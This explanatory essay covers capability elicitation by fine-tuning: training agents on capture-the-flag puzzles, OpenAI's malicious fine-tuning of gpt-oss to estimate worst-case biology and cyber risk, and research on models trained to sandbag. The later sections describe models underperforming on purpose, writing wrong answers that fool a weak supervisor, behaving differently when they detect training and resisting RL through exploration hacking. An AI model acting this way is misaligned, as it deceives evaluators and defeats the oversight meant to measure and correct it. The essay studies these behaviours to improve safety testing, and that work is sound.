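A capture-the-flag puzzle is a computer-security exercise in which the solver has to find a hidden string called the flag. These puzzles are convenient for training because a program can check the answer at once. OpenAI used them in its worst-case training of gpt-oss. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, prepared 658 puzzles and had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt them. The models solved 274 of the puzzles, and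 the team kept 486 of the successful trajectories.

They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models and tested them on 323 other puzzles. The last column gives the same models' scores after training on 9,464 trajectories from Cyber-Zero, an earlier project that generated its data without running the puzzles.

| Model | Untrained | 486 checked trajectories | 9,464 synthetic trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
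| Qwen3 14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Trained on about 5% as many trajectories as the synthetic set contains, the largest model made 87% of the gain it made with that set, and the smallest made 57%. The largest model may have needed less data because it already had more of the ability, but the two sets also differ in quality. Half of the largest model's improvement, about 16 of 32 additional puzzles, came from a high-school test. On professional-level puzzles, its score rose from 5% to 17.5%, which is only five more puzzles out of 40.

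The training run was small, with about 60 updates from two passes through the trajectories in batches of 16. The team also dropped every trajectory longer than 32,768 tokens, so the model trained mainly on puzzles with fairly short solutions. Longer examples might have helped more on the hard puzzles.

The largest trained model scored higher than either of its teachers, which averaged 30.3% and 24.5% on the same test. Training may have brought out an ability the student already had, but the demonstrations were also better than the teachers' usual work. The teachers had several attempts at each puzzle, and for 150 puzzles they could read solutions that people had published online. Zhuo and colleagues removed these hints from the trajectories before training, so the student learned to take steps unaided that a teacher may have found only with help.

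Wei and colleagues used no teacher. They tested how far an attacker could improve an agent with eight GPU-hours, costing less than $36, and no outside help. Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, tried 54 high-school puzzles and produced 33 successful trajectories. After five passes of training on these, it did better than the original model on 36 held-out puzzles from the same competition, whether it had one attempt or several. Collecting the trajectories, training and testing took 7.1 GPU-hours, including 4.3 for training.

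Extending training to ten passes made the model more likely to solve a practice puzzle on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in several attempts, because those attempts had become too similar.

Wei and colleagues found that when an attacker can retry freely, the same eight GPU-hours are better spent on improving the prompt than on training the model. After each failure, the model read its own trajectory and added advice to the prompt for its next attempt. The study's main result was a gain of more than 40% over the untrained agent's 58% success rate using this method. Some of that gain comes from retrying, because the comparison is between a series of attempts and a single one. Training is more useful to an attacker who gets only one attempt at the real target, because the model can practise on other targets first.

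### Habits, imitation and new skill

An agent may improve because it formats its tool calls properly and keeps working, because it copies a stronger teacher's way of working, or because it learns something new about the task. Better formatting and persistence are clearly elicitation, learning something new is not, and copying a teacher can be either.

A different scaffold can raise a model's score without any training. Pan and colleagues' main scaffold, OpenHands, lets the model plan its own work, while MoatlessTools takes it through fixed stages. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 bugs, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model fixed 3.0% with OpenHands and 19.0% with MoatlessTools. Training on 491 teacher trajectories raised the OpenHands score to 15.3%, still below the untrained model's score with MoatlessTools. Much of the gain from training could therefore have come from organising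 the work better. But MoatlessTools supplies part of the plan, so its score doesn't show what the model could do alone.

After training, the model's average run on those 300 bugs grew from 15.5 turns to 29.3, which suggests that it had learned to persist. The larger score did not come from avoiding loops, since the share of runs in which the model got stuck rose slightly, from 16.7% to 18.1%.

Yang and colleagues tested whether repetitive loops were lowering their trained agent's score. The agent repeated one type of command at least ten times in a row in over a quarter of its runs, and nearly 90% of those runs failed. The researchers changed the scaffold to warn the agent about repetition and, if necessary, make it choose another action. The loops became much rarer, but the score fell slightly, from 40.2% to 38.4%. The agent was probably repeating itself because it was unable to make progress.

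Another experiment shows how closely a student copies its teacher's habits. Claude, the teacher, had no need to write a script to reproduce the bug when the task description included a failing test. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those trajectories tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 test runs. The same model did so in 379 runs when it was trained on trajectories from tasks with ordinary bug reports. It may have been able to write such scripts all along, but how often it tried depended on the demonstrations.

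If training improved only general habits such as persistence, the benefit should carry over to other programming languages. Yang and colleagues trained their model only on Python. On 300 bugs in nine other languages, it fixed 8.4%, compared with 6.5% before training and 43% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is the best evidence that much of the gain was specific to Python. It doesn't prove that the model learned new facts about Python, because training may also have made it worse at other languages. In some runs, for example, the agent wrote Python-like code in files that were clearly in another language.

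Training on a single project seems more likely to have given the agent new knowledge. After the trained agent received further training on 700 trajectories from SymPy, a mathematics library, its score on later SymPy bugs rose from 33.3% to 42.4%. There were only 22 of these bugs, so the agent fixed about two more.

In software repair, the gains were much smaller when models trained on their own successes instead of a teacher's. With MoatlessTools, Pan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved from 7% to 10% after two rounds, while the 32-billion-parameter model went from 19.0% to 19.7%. With OpenHands, they added 868 of the larger trained model's own successes to the 491 teacher trajectories and retrained the original model on the combined set. The score fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. Training on correct solutions can make a model worse, so an evaluator without a stronger teacher shouldn't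 treat a poor result from this method as the model's limit.

Wei and colleagues' self-training worked better, probably because their model already solved more than half of the puzzles. The model had 12 attempts at each puzzle, which is too few to show whether the untrained model would have caught up given more attempts, as base models did in Yue and colleagues' maths experiments.

Most of these models had little practice as agents before the experiments. A model that its developer has already trained to use tools over many turns probably makes fewer recurring mistakes for further training to correct. But a higher starting score doesn't guarantee a small gain. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a newer model than those in the earlier experiments, rose from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified. It started about 15 points higher than the older 32-billion-parameter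 model and still gained more.

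## Worst-case training of OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI has used this sort of training to help decide whether to release a model. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which reason at length before they answer and can use tools. A company that publishes weights cannot take them back or control what people do with them. Earlier open-weight releases had mostly come with figures on how often the model refuses harmful requests, which are a poor guide to what it can do once someone has retrained it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it. They describe this method, which they call *malicious fine-tuning*, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. No other developer has published as full an account of using fine-tuning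 in a release decision.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, has a threshold called High. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach this threshold, and whether releasing it would give attackers a more dangerous open-weight model than those already available.

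The team imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good RL software, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained away the model's refusals, then simulated this attacker by giving gpt-oss more RL with the same software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

That budget is large for a model of this size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for the larger model at 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the run cost about $4.2 million, which the attacker's budget might almost have covered. The imagined attacker is limited more by know-how than by money. The model card leaves for later an estimate of what the malicious training would cost.

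Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. The limit it sets holds only if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers. OpenAI's researchers probably met that condition in August 2025, but the weights are permanently public, and attackers can use methods invented later. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed the method for OpenAI, mentions another route that the study left out. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and publish the result, which an attacker with few resources could use as a starting point.

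The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI did no special training for this. The team judged that gpt-oss was far from the threshold, and that a little more training on software engineering and research would add hardly anything because the original training already included so much. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

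### Where the biology data came from

RL needs problems with answers that something can check, and dangerous biology has few of these. Wallace and colleagues combined several kinds of material.

OpenAI took some of the training data from public benchmarks: graduate-level biology questions, the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, problems about cloning DNA, and a test of understanding laboratory protocols. Public benchmarks are cheap to use because someone else has paid to make them. They are also realistic training data, because an attacker can download them too. However, a benchmark is not much use for testing a model that has been trained on it.

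OpenAI also added sets of its own. It made one with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, by brainstorming about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down. Others covered translation in biology and multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry. The team points out that a novice probably lacks the expertise to put some of these sets together, so the trained model should be more capable than one a novice could produce.

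A third source of training data was synthetic. Early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, insert errors into protocols from the internet. They then trained gpt-oss to find the errors. Greenblatt and colleagues had used the same method for code critiques. The location of each inserted error is known, so the training set includes correct answers even for errors that o3 could not have found by itself. But because o3 chooses which errors to insert, they may be more obvious than the ones people make in the lab, or of a different kind.

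The team also used the data behind Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, because browsing had raised biology scores in earlier tests. During training, the model learned to alternate between reasoning and looking things up. The tests therefore measure the model with web access, which is how an attacker would use it.

### Puzzles for cybersecurity

Data is easier to find for hacking, since capture-the-flag competitions publish their puzzles and a program can check the answer. OpenAI had sorted its collection into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, with some puzzles left unsorted. Wallace and colleagues divided the material like this:

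| Use | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Training | 264 high-school, collegiate and unsorted puzzles |
| Validation, to decide when to stop training | Cybench, a public benchmark, minus puzzles that also appear in the other sets |
| Final test | The professional puzzles |

The split makes the test puzzles harder than the training puzzles, so the result depends on skills carrying over to harder problems. The team had to keep the professional puzzles out of training for the score to be meaningful, but an attacker would have no reason to do so. The trained model was therefore probably somewhat weaker than one an attacker could have made from the same collection.

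Because the puzzles were public, the model could have found solutions by searching the web. The team had o3 compile a list of sites with solutions or source code for each puzzle, repeated the search several times, and blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page that contained the flag or, in most cases, the puzzle's name. They saw no cheating through the browser. The blocks could not remove solutions that gpt-oss might have read in pretraining, but those would have raised its score, and an overestimate is less of a problem in a worst-case test than an underestimate.

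### What makes such data scarce

The main shortage is of experts. For a new test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, and then to describe a mistake and its consequences. Other experts checked the more than 100 protocols submitted and judged 52 good enough, with three questions each. Another 12 scientists then answered one question per protocol to show what a good human score would be. OpenAI used all 156 questions for testing, and the training data for the same skill came from o3.

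Secrecy makes the shortage worse. A laboratory that holds detailed data on dangerous procedures has good reason not to share it, and OpenAI published only an outline of its training recipe and did not release the trained models. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, also has three biology benchmarks that it does not make public, according to its *2025 in Review*. Keeping a benchmark private stops its questions from ending up in training data, but other researchers then can't check for bad questions or run the test on their own models.

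Overlap between training and test data is a problem even when no question appears in both. The cloning problems in the training set and ProtocolQA, one of the main biology tests, come from the same collection, LAB-Bench. Gryphon Scientific helped make both the tacit-knowledge training data and two of the tests. The model may have learned something about how these people write questions, which would raise its score without making it more useful to an attacker. This too errs on the side of caution, but it makes the comparison with other models less fair, since they did not get the same practice.

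Most of the data and tests were also harmless proxies for work that is too dangerous to test directly. Finding a mistake in an ordinary protocol, for example, uses much the same skill as finding one in a dangerous protocol. Proxies are common in the field because they are easy to grade and compare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about half of OpenAI's biorisk evaluations and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

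A proxy is better at ruling out an ability than at establishing it. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that does badly on their hacking puzzles very probably lacks skills that a real attack needs, but a model that does well may still fail in a real network. Training on proxies adds another problem, because if gpt-oss had learned from harmless protocols and then improved on other harmless protocols, nobody would know how much of the improvement carried over to dangerous ones.

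### Learning from a weaker teacher

When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3 in 2024, it instead trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When the model under test is a developer's newest and strongest, an older model is often the best available source of demonstrations, and it can produce any number of them without an expert having to write them.

Greenblatt and colleagues object that a weak demonstrator makes the model it trains look less capable than it is, as happened with their password-locked models. They did not run the test on Claude 3, so they argue by analogy and have not measured how much that evaluation missed. Weak demonstrations could well hide more of an ordinary model's ability, because it has not been trained to give its good answers as a locked model has. The objection matters only when an evaluation finds no dangerous capability, since a model that proves dangerous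 after poor training is still dangerous.

Discarding the older model's failures helps when a program can check the result, as with bug fixes or capture-the-flag challenges. But the remaining successes come mostly from easier tasks. If the older model solves one task in ten, the newer model is trained on no demonstrations of the other nine, which are the tasks that would show whether it has surpassed the older model.

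OpenAI avoided most of this trouble because RL lets a model learn from its own successes, and because the company had in-house models stronger than gpt-oss. It used one of them, a precursor of o3, to generate cybersecurity demonstrations. A developer testing its best model has no stronger model to use, so it has to rely on RL, human experts or problems with a built-in answer, like the protocols with errors added.

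### Results in biology

gpt-oss came closest to the High threshold in biology. In this table, the expert score for Gryphon Free Response comes from the paper and the others come from the model card.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | gpt-oss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice answers on unwritten know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answer) | Between the two |
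| ProtocolQA | Corrections to mistakes in published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Corrections to mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Removing refusals is clearly elicitation, but the browser supplies facts that the model may not have learned. By their account, only a modest share of the improvement came from what the model learned from the specialised biology data.

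The fine-tuned gpt-oss did least well on protocols, the skill that the o3-made data was meant to improve. Either gpt-oss could not learn the skill from a short run, or the synthetic errors were poor preparation for real ones. The results don't show which explanation is right. An attacker with real protocols and real mistakes might get further, but only if the synthetic errors were the problem. The team also did not try more pretraining on the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data, though they think it might have helped.

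The team tried using more compute at test time. They had the model answer each multiple-choice question several times independently and took the most common answer, but the score did not change.

OpenAI mainly compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High in biology. A model that does no better than o3 should therefore be below High as well. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which reports results for the release version of gpt-oss instead of a near-final one, o3 scored higher on all four tests.

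The margin below OpenAI's High threshold was smaller than "below o3" suggests. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold because it had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, OpenAI had treated its next major biology-relevant system, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Much of the case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended on its being bad at correcting protocols.

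ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score of around 40% has a sampling error of about 9 points in either direction. The expert scores are also imprecise, because with 12 scientists the 80th percentile is roughly the score of the third-best person, and one different volunteer could have changed it. OpenAI describes the 54% for ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score in the model card but as the 80th percentile in the paper.

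SecureBio tested the trained gpt-oss on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and knowledge that only a few experts have. Averaged over these four tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also gave it longer design and agent tasks and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI's summary is that the model was better than DeepSeek overall but below o3 in reliability and depth, which puts it behind o3 on longer work.

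### Results in cybersecurity

Training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional hacking puzzles rose by less than the measurement uncertainty and ended three points below o3's. The team ran 16 attempts at each puzzle and reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. This measure is generous because, by the usual estimate, a puzzle the model solved once in 16 attempts counts as 75% solved, and one it solved twice counts as 95%.

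The team also used five *cyber ranges*, small simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps. No model, including o3, completed any unaided. OpenAI reports no successes with hints either, although the paper seems to allow for some.

Wallace and colleagues then looked for the reasons. Removing refusals and giving the model a browser had helped most in biology, but they helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity task, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs, and what it found helped with the task in only 4%.

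Most failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its tools could run, wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes in calling tools, dropped promising ideas early, or gave up and guessed the flag. On the cyber ranges, it often used the hints poorly. Training on trajectories reduced much the same faults in weaker agents. The team finds it unsurprising that puzzle training changed little, because gpt-oss had already had a lot of general training as an agent. As released, it solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while the Qwen2.5-Coder models in the earlier experiments started at 7% or less.

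That explains why the gain was small, but it also makes the low score less reassuring. If the model failed because it managed its time badly, the test did not reach the limit of the model's security knowledge. A better scaffold, or later advances in general agent training, might fix these faults without adding any knowledge of hacking. The team acknowledges that its scaffolds were basic and that other researchers had done better with designs that split the work among several agents. The training data also included plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

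They tried three other ways to raise the score, and none added more than four points:

- They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by the precursor of o3. They also had gpt-oss reword those runs first, so that the demonstrations would be closer to its own style. Neither version helped.
- They had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best one, which brought a minor improvement.
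- They looked at how far repeated attempts would go.

The failure of the demonstrations is the most surprising of these results, since the teacher was a stronger model and only its successes went into the training set. But those successes came from high-school and unsorted puzzles, while the test used professional ones. gpt-oss may already have been reliable at everything the demonstrations showed.

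For repeated attempts, the team fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. From the fitted curve they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75% on the professional set. Elsewhere the paper gives "hundreds" as the number for only 50%, so the estimate is rough. The practical point survives this. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer can afford hundreds of attempts, whereas someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before.

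### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI's second question was whether gpt-oss would give attackers more capability than the models they could already download. In biology, the maliciously trained version scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and indistinguishably from both of them and Qwen3 Thinking on the written questions about threats. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench, where the version without malicious training also beat the other models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do.

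The rival models got no malicious fine-tuning. The team used jailbreaks to get past their refusals, but the models also had no browser on OpenAI's own tests. The closest to a trained rival was Perplexity's Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The rivals' scores therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from them. For the decision about gpt-oss, this errs on the safe side, since a fully trained gpt-oss that only matches its untrained rivals would probably fall behind them if they had the same training. But it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how dangerous open-weight models are in total, because the comparison measures worst-case ability for only one of them.

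The team concedes another drawback of relying on the comparison. If every developer may release a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one already public, a series of such releases can reach the High threshold without any one of them looking like a large step. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study and raised the baseline. The team recommends also looking at a model's absolute level of danger.

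### What outsiders could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent. When METR asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, OpenAI included the protocols with o3's errors in them. METR also asked for checks on ProtocolQA itself. An earlier version had given scores that were too high, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected one.

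The review was narrow, though. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 working days with data it could obtain, which ruled out commissioning a large new set of expert problems. The draft METR first saw had results for another model, o4-mini, instead of gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference from its published account at OpenAI's request, but it says its conclusions did not change.

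METR's main remaining complaint is about the threshold for rating a model High. When METR asked which scores would meet it, OpenAI first replied that the decision is holistic. It later said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the malicious training. Readers can see that the model did worse than experts at correcting protocols, but not how much better it would have had to do for OpenAI to decide against the release.

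### What has changed since

The comparison with o3 is badly out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned in December that its upcoming models would probably pose a high cybersecurity risk.

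Biology scores have risen as well. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the OpenAI model scored 68% on World-Class Biology, the test of very specialised knowledge that SecureBio had also used on gpt-oss, and outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's short exercises in network attack and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but could not break into fully hardened targets. Irregular's exercises are not the ones OpenAI used in 2025, when no model could finish a simple cyber range, but the improvement since then is clear.

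Those are closed models, which attackers can't download, but open-weight models are not far behind. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks and found the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as good as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest closed models from four months before its release. The gap had been wider in AISI's 2025 tests. If AISI tested GLM-5.2 as released, malicious fine-tuning might make it more capable still. The gpt-oss finding therefore can't be applied to newer open-weight models. It also partly reflected the state of open-weight models in August 2025, when they were still clearly below what OpenAI considered High.

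This makes the exercise more worthwhile now than it was the first time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, and proposes extending it to other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another or editing its weights directly. No developer or institute is known to have published a full repeat in 2026, but an unpublished one may exist, since companies don't publish all their safety tests.

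Some related work covers parts of OpenAI's method. SecureBio's experts examined a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual refusals, which corresponds to the first stage of the method but not to the training on specialised tasks. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2, a specialised DNA model, on viruses missing from its training data. They assumed a similar attacker with access to public biological datasets. Their study dates from October 2025, when Evo 2 was already public, so it could not inform the decision to release the model.

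## Models trained to underperform

OpenAI tested gpt-oss to find out what an attacker could turn it into. An evaluator may also worry that the model itself could sandbag to look less dangerous than it is. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* argues that this problem goes beyond tests of dangerous abilities. Developers will want strong models to do safety research and monitor other models, and a misaligned model could do that work badly on purpose.

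Researchers study the problem with stand-ins which, like the password-locked models, they have trained to underperform.

### Prompting and training in a blind test

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a blind test of this kind run by AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one benchmark unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not underperform. A blue team without the passwords had to work out which models were underperforming.

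For the first 160 working hours, the blue team could not train the models and relied mainly on prompting. It tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising jumps in score. Honest models often gained at least as much as the underperformers, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task. The models also responded to different prompts, so comparing them with Llama 3.1 8B, a model the team trusted, was misleading. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a commentary on the project, report that the team put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models but at only 25% for one of the underperformers, which it called "the only model that should be deployed".

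The blue team then had another 80 hours, during which it could train the models. For each benchmark, it took one solution by Claude Opus, a stronger model, to a problem that the model under test had struggled with. It trained the model on this solution for many epochs and kept the saved copy that improved most. On every benchmark where the team tried this with the first underperformer, code-named Cedar, the trained model did better than the original did when given its password.

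The second underperformer, Oak, held back only on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. The blue team missed this because it ran out of time to set up training with tools. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Much of that gain must therefore have come from the demonstration teaching Oak something or bringing out an ability that the password did not, so the password score was not the highest Oak could reach.

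Training on other material was less reliable. Cedar underperformed on many benchmarks, and one demonstration from a science test also raised its score on the puzzles by 17 points. Oak was not sandbagging on a reasoning test, and a demonstration from that test raised its score there by 7 points but did not raise its score on the puzzles. Redwood Research had described this failure using the example of a model that sandbags only on collusion. The Oak result also limits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that demonstrations in one subject unlock the others, because their models were locked on all the subjects.

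Anti-refusal training didn't help with either model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but benchmark scores mostly fell too. Hofstätter and colleagues had got better results from it, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that earlier experiments often used training questions much closer to the test.

### Why a gain does not prove sandbagging

Even with training, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. One honest model gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and the team still believed it was sandbagging. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team knew to be honest, gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

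Fine-tuning also improves honest models, because they underperform for ordinary reasons such as a poor prompt or an unfamiliar format. Taylor and Bloom point out that a password lock has the same structure, since in both cases a change in circumstances makes the model do better. The size of the gain shows how far the model was below its best, but not why. They say that the researchers could have made the two kinds of underperformance easier to separate by training the honest models to their full ability before the game. An auditor of a real model can't rely on such training having been done.

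False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags, and training produces a large gain in that model and in a fifth of the others. About 21 of the 100 would show a large gain, but only one of them would be sandbagging.

An evaluator who only wants to measure an ability can largely ignore whether the model is sandbagging. If training raises the model's score, the higher score is the better estimate, whatever caused the increase. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers train models on the tasks they will be tested on, without first determining whether the models are sandbagging. Detecting sandbagging is still worthwhile, because a developer would want to know if a model had been deceiving its testers.

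### Training with a weaker supervisor

The blue team could use a stronger model's demonstrations, but a developer testing its best model has no stronger model to provide them and may also be unable to check the answers. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether training still works under these conditions.

Their stand-in was a version of gpt-oss-120b. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, it gave plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time when its system prompt told it to. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The supervisor was either GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker than gpt-oss-120b, or Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker. The blue team also had ten answers that it knew to be correct. The Decoder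 gives these results:

| Training | Share of true performance recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| SFT on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| SFT on the ten correct answers | 83–99% |
| SFT on a supervisor's answers, then RL | 88–99% |

SFT on a supervisor's answers stops the model from giving the wrong answers it was trained to give, but it also trains the model to copy the supervisor's mistakes. This does little harm when the supervisor is as good as GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 8B gets most olympiad problems wrong, so a model that imitates it closely will get many of them wrong too. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen the same effect when they trained locked models on a weak model's answers.

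RL alone almost always failed. In this experiment the supervisor's judgement of each answer served as the reward, and the supervisor could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the supervisor approves a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. The average reward is

p·s + (1 − p)·f = f + p·(s − f).

The model can raise its average reward by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If a sandbagging model is right 1% of the time, and its supervisor approves 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, its average reward is 0.503. Getting everything right would raise the reward to 0.8, while learning to write wrong answers that the supervisor approves 90% of the time would raise it to about 0.9. Convincing wrong answers are also close to what the model already writes, and it rarely produces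 right answers for training to reinforce. The Decoder reports that nearly all the RL runs on olympiad mathematics brought no real improvement, even though the rewards went up.

Running SFT before RL gives RL more right answers to reinforce. If SFT raises p to 40%, right answers are common, and RL makes them more common still because the supervisor approves them more often than wrong ones. The supervisor no longer has to solve the problems, only to prefer right answers to wrong ones on average, which is easier. The model could still get more reward by deceiving the supervisor, but SFT seems to make that harder, since SFT followed by RL also worked on a version of the model that had already learned to fool its supervisor.

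SFT on just ten correct answers did nearly as well as the two stages together, so an evaluator who can get ten reliable solutions may not need a supervisor. The two-stage method is most useful where nobody can produce that many, as may happen with open-ended research. But the researchers tested it on problems with known answers, because otherwise they could not have measured how much performance it recovered.

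### Models that can tell when they are in training

Ryd and colleagues found that the method depends on the model being unable to distinguish training from deployment. They tested another version of the model with cues that showed whether it was in training or deployment. With Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor, recovery after both stages fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science, The Decoder reports. In some runs, SFT reduced the sandbagging and RL then partly restored it, because the model learned to answer correctly during training, which earned the reward, while still answering incorrectly in deployment.

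This is a serious failure for a developer who wants good work from the model. It matters less for a test of ability, because a model that answers correctly during RL has already shown that it can do the task. Evaluators with access to the model's training attempts should therefore check them as well as the final test. SFT offers no such check, because the model learns from other people's answers instead of writing its own.

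SFT may also give the model a cue for when to underperform. Redwood Research notes that language models may be able to recognise text they did not write. A model could then imitate a demonstration as well as possible during training, but still do badly whenever it recognises the preceding words as its own. One proposed remedy is to insert human text into the model's answers at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict whether human text or its own will come next.

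### Other ways training could fail

A model can also resist RL by deliberately never trying a good answer, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. The evidence for this is fairly good, at least in models trained to underperform. *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities* reports that a version of Qwen3-14B could resist RL on biosecurity questions, though not reliably, and that its written reasoning revealed the resistance. In Ryd and colleagues' experiment, RL on the ten correct answers failed for this reason too, since the model hardly ever tried a right answer.

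If nobody can provide a few demonstrations to get RL started, people may still be able to suggest an approach and check whether the model follows it, as Redwood Research proposes. This won't work if no person would think of the best approach.

The same limitation affects SFT on human demonstrations, because a model's best way of doing a task may differ from a person's. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts would check less often and might do worse. The stronger the model, the more likely human demonstrations are to lower its score.

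None of the experiments on sandbagging tested this with human demonstrations, but demonstrations by other models provide related evidence. *How to reduce capability degradation from off model SFT* describes attempts to remove hidden bad behaviour by training a model on another model's answers, which can damage its abilities. A little further training on the original model's answers often restored those abilities without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. The researchers did not test a model whose answers were designed to spoil this second step, as a sandbagging model's might be.

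SFT could also need more demonstrations than anyone can afford, but so far one has been enough for Cedar and Oak, and ten for gpt-oss-120b. Redwood Research suggests this might hold more generally because "don't hold back" is a simple rule, like "don't refuse", and a model needs few examples to learn a simple rule. But most of the tasks were short. A demonstration of a month-long research project would cost far more, and one example might not show the model what to do differently.

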